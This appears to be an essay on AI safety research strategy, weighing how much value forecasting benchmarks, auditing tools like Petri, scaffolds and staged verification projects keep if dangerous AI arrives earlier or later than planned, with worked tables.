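Some work takes a fixed amount of time no matter how much AI labour is available. Commenting on Nesov's post, avturchin gave the example of ageing research, much of which tracks slow changes over many years. AI may one day analyse the data in minutes, but only if someone started collecting it long before.

Long-range forecasting has the same limit. Even on short-range questions, a new system has to wait about ten days for a preliminary result on ForecastBench and 50 days for a place on its main leaderboard. Suppose the team wants to know how far officials can trust AI forecasts made three years ahead. If it asks its questions in January 2027, the results arrive in January 2030, just as the danger it planned for begins. If the danger comes in January 2028, the team has no results. If it comes in 2035, the team has time to finish two rounds, while a team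 that started in 2030 can finish only one.

A team should check that the process is slow before relying on this. Finnveden has suggested training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it to predict what happened next. This could test three-year forecasts without a three-year wait. It is hard to do because websites update old articles, which reveals what happened later. Developers would also have to put the training text in date order before a large training run begins, which they can't do at short notice. If they solved these problems in 2029, most of the advantage of starting the slow test in 2027 would disappear.

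There is no such shortcut for a treaty that inspectors have to test in several countries, or for an experiment on living animals. This kind of work keeps most of its value if the danger comes later than expected, but loses almost all of it if the danger comes much earlier.

### Tools already in use

Petri is an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Anthropic released it in 2025 to speed up safety research. A year later, Chen and colleagues used it to test whether their fixes still worked in conversations that no agent had trained for. They also used it as the target for two teams of twelve agents, which spent a week reducing all ten faults at once in much larger models.

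An auditing tool that researchers already use has done some good, even if its team planned for the wrong date. If dangerous AI arrives in 2028, researchers will know how to use the tool and will have found many of its bugs. If dangerous AI doesn't arrive until 2035, a better tool will have replaced this one, but the fixes people tested with it may have led to other fixes.

A tool in use today can also change what people prepare for. Finnveden hoped that impressive early demonstrations would persuade AI companies and governments to invest in better tools. Demonstrations can do this even if their methods fail with later models. He was only moderately confident, because officials may rely on their general impression of how clever AI is and ignore a demonstration in one field.

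### The kinds compared

The table gives the share of a tool's planned value that would probably survive each error.

| Kind of work | Example | Danger comes in 2028 instead of 2030 | Danger comes in 2035 instead of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds for one generation of models | Resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Most, if already in use | Almost none, because models outgrow them or write their own |
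| Datasets, records and tests | ForecastBench | Most for tests, little for data nobody has trained on | Much, with upkeep |
| Interfaces, trust and readiness | A forecasting service with published results | Much for the interface, some for trust | Little for the interface, most for trust if the tool deserves it |
| Commitments of computing power | Fees for automated safety researchers | Most, if projects are ready | Most, if the promise holds |
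| Unfinished research agendas | Wentworth's plan | Perhaps a tenth | Much, unless AI can easily redo the work |
| Work that slow processes limit | Three-year forecasting questions | Almost none | Most, unless someone finds a shortcut |
| Tools already in use | Petri | Most | Some, through results and later tools |

Only commitments of computing power keep most of their value in both columns, and that depends on conditions a small team can't control. Of the things such a team could make itself, tests come closest to keeping most of their value in both.

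### Why the safest choice may not be the best

The table doesn't show how valuable each tool would be at full value. Suppose a project to record research work would keep 90% of its value whenever the danger came. A verification system would keep none of its value if the danger came early and all of it if the danger came late, but its full value would be three times that of the recording project. The verification system is then the better choice unless the chance of an early danger is above 70%.

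A team's contribution to a tool can also become worthless while the tool itself stays useful, as may happen with forecasting bots that hobbyists can build in a week. This is a particular problem for tools already in use, because companies tend to move into whatever is useful now. Finnveden's advice to avoid work that industry already wants to do is therefore in tension with the advice to build something people can use today. The best opportunities may be tools that help safety researchers but don't interest anyone else.

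The value of each kind of work also depends on what other work is being done. A company that has committed a lot of computing power but has no good tests gains more from a test than from committing more computing power. So a team should ask what its likely users lack. If it sees others preparing for a late danger, it can reasonably build something that only helps with an early one.

### Delivering in stages

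A team can often reduce its losses by finishing a usable version early, without changing what it builds. Suppose a verification system takes five years and is worth 100 units if it is complete when the danger begins. The team could instead release a simple version after one year, worth 20 units, and a better one after three, worth 50. The extra releases take effort, so the final system is worth only 90.

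Two forecasts illustrate this effect. The cautious one matches Ord's probabilities of 10% within three years and 20% within five, with an assumed 3% for the first year. The other is invented to represent someone who expects the danger much sooner.

| | Cautious forecast | Early forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Danger in year 1 | 3% | 10% |
| Danger in years 2 and 3 | 7% | 30% |
| Danger in years 4 and 5 | 10% | 20% |
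| Danger later than that | 80% | 40% |
| **Average value, one release at the end** | **80** | **40** |
| **Average value, three releases** | **78.4** | **52** |

Working in stages loses the team 1.6 units under the cautious forecast and gains it 12 under the early one. A team that can't decide between the forecasts should therefore work in stages, unless the early releases would take far more effort than assumed here. After each release, the team can also look at its users and the latest forecasts and change its plans, a benefit these figures don't include.

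Building a tool in stages works only if each version is useful by itself. Half of a verification scheme may verify nothing, and a rival government that finds an error in the first version may refuse to look at the second. Users may also get attached to an early design, making it hard to replace. Keeping the lasting parts of a project separate from the temporary ones reduces this risk.

In the first few months of 2027, the team with the research assistant could put a thin scaffold around the best available model and have safety researchers use it for real work. With the researchers' consent, the team would record which suggestions they accepted, which they rejected and why. With every new model, the team would follow Anthropic's advice and ask which parts of the scaffold it could remove. If the danger came in January 2028, researchers would already have a working assistant. If it came in 2035,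 none of the original software would be left, but the team would have eight years of expert judgements for training and testing whatever had replaced it.
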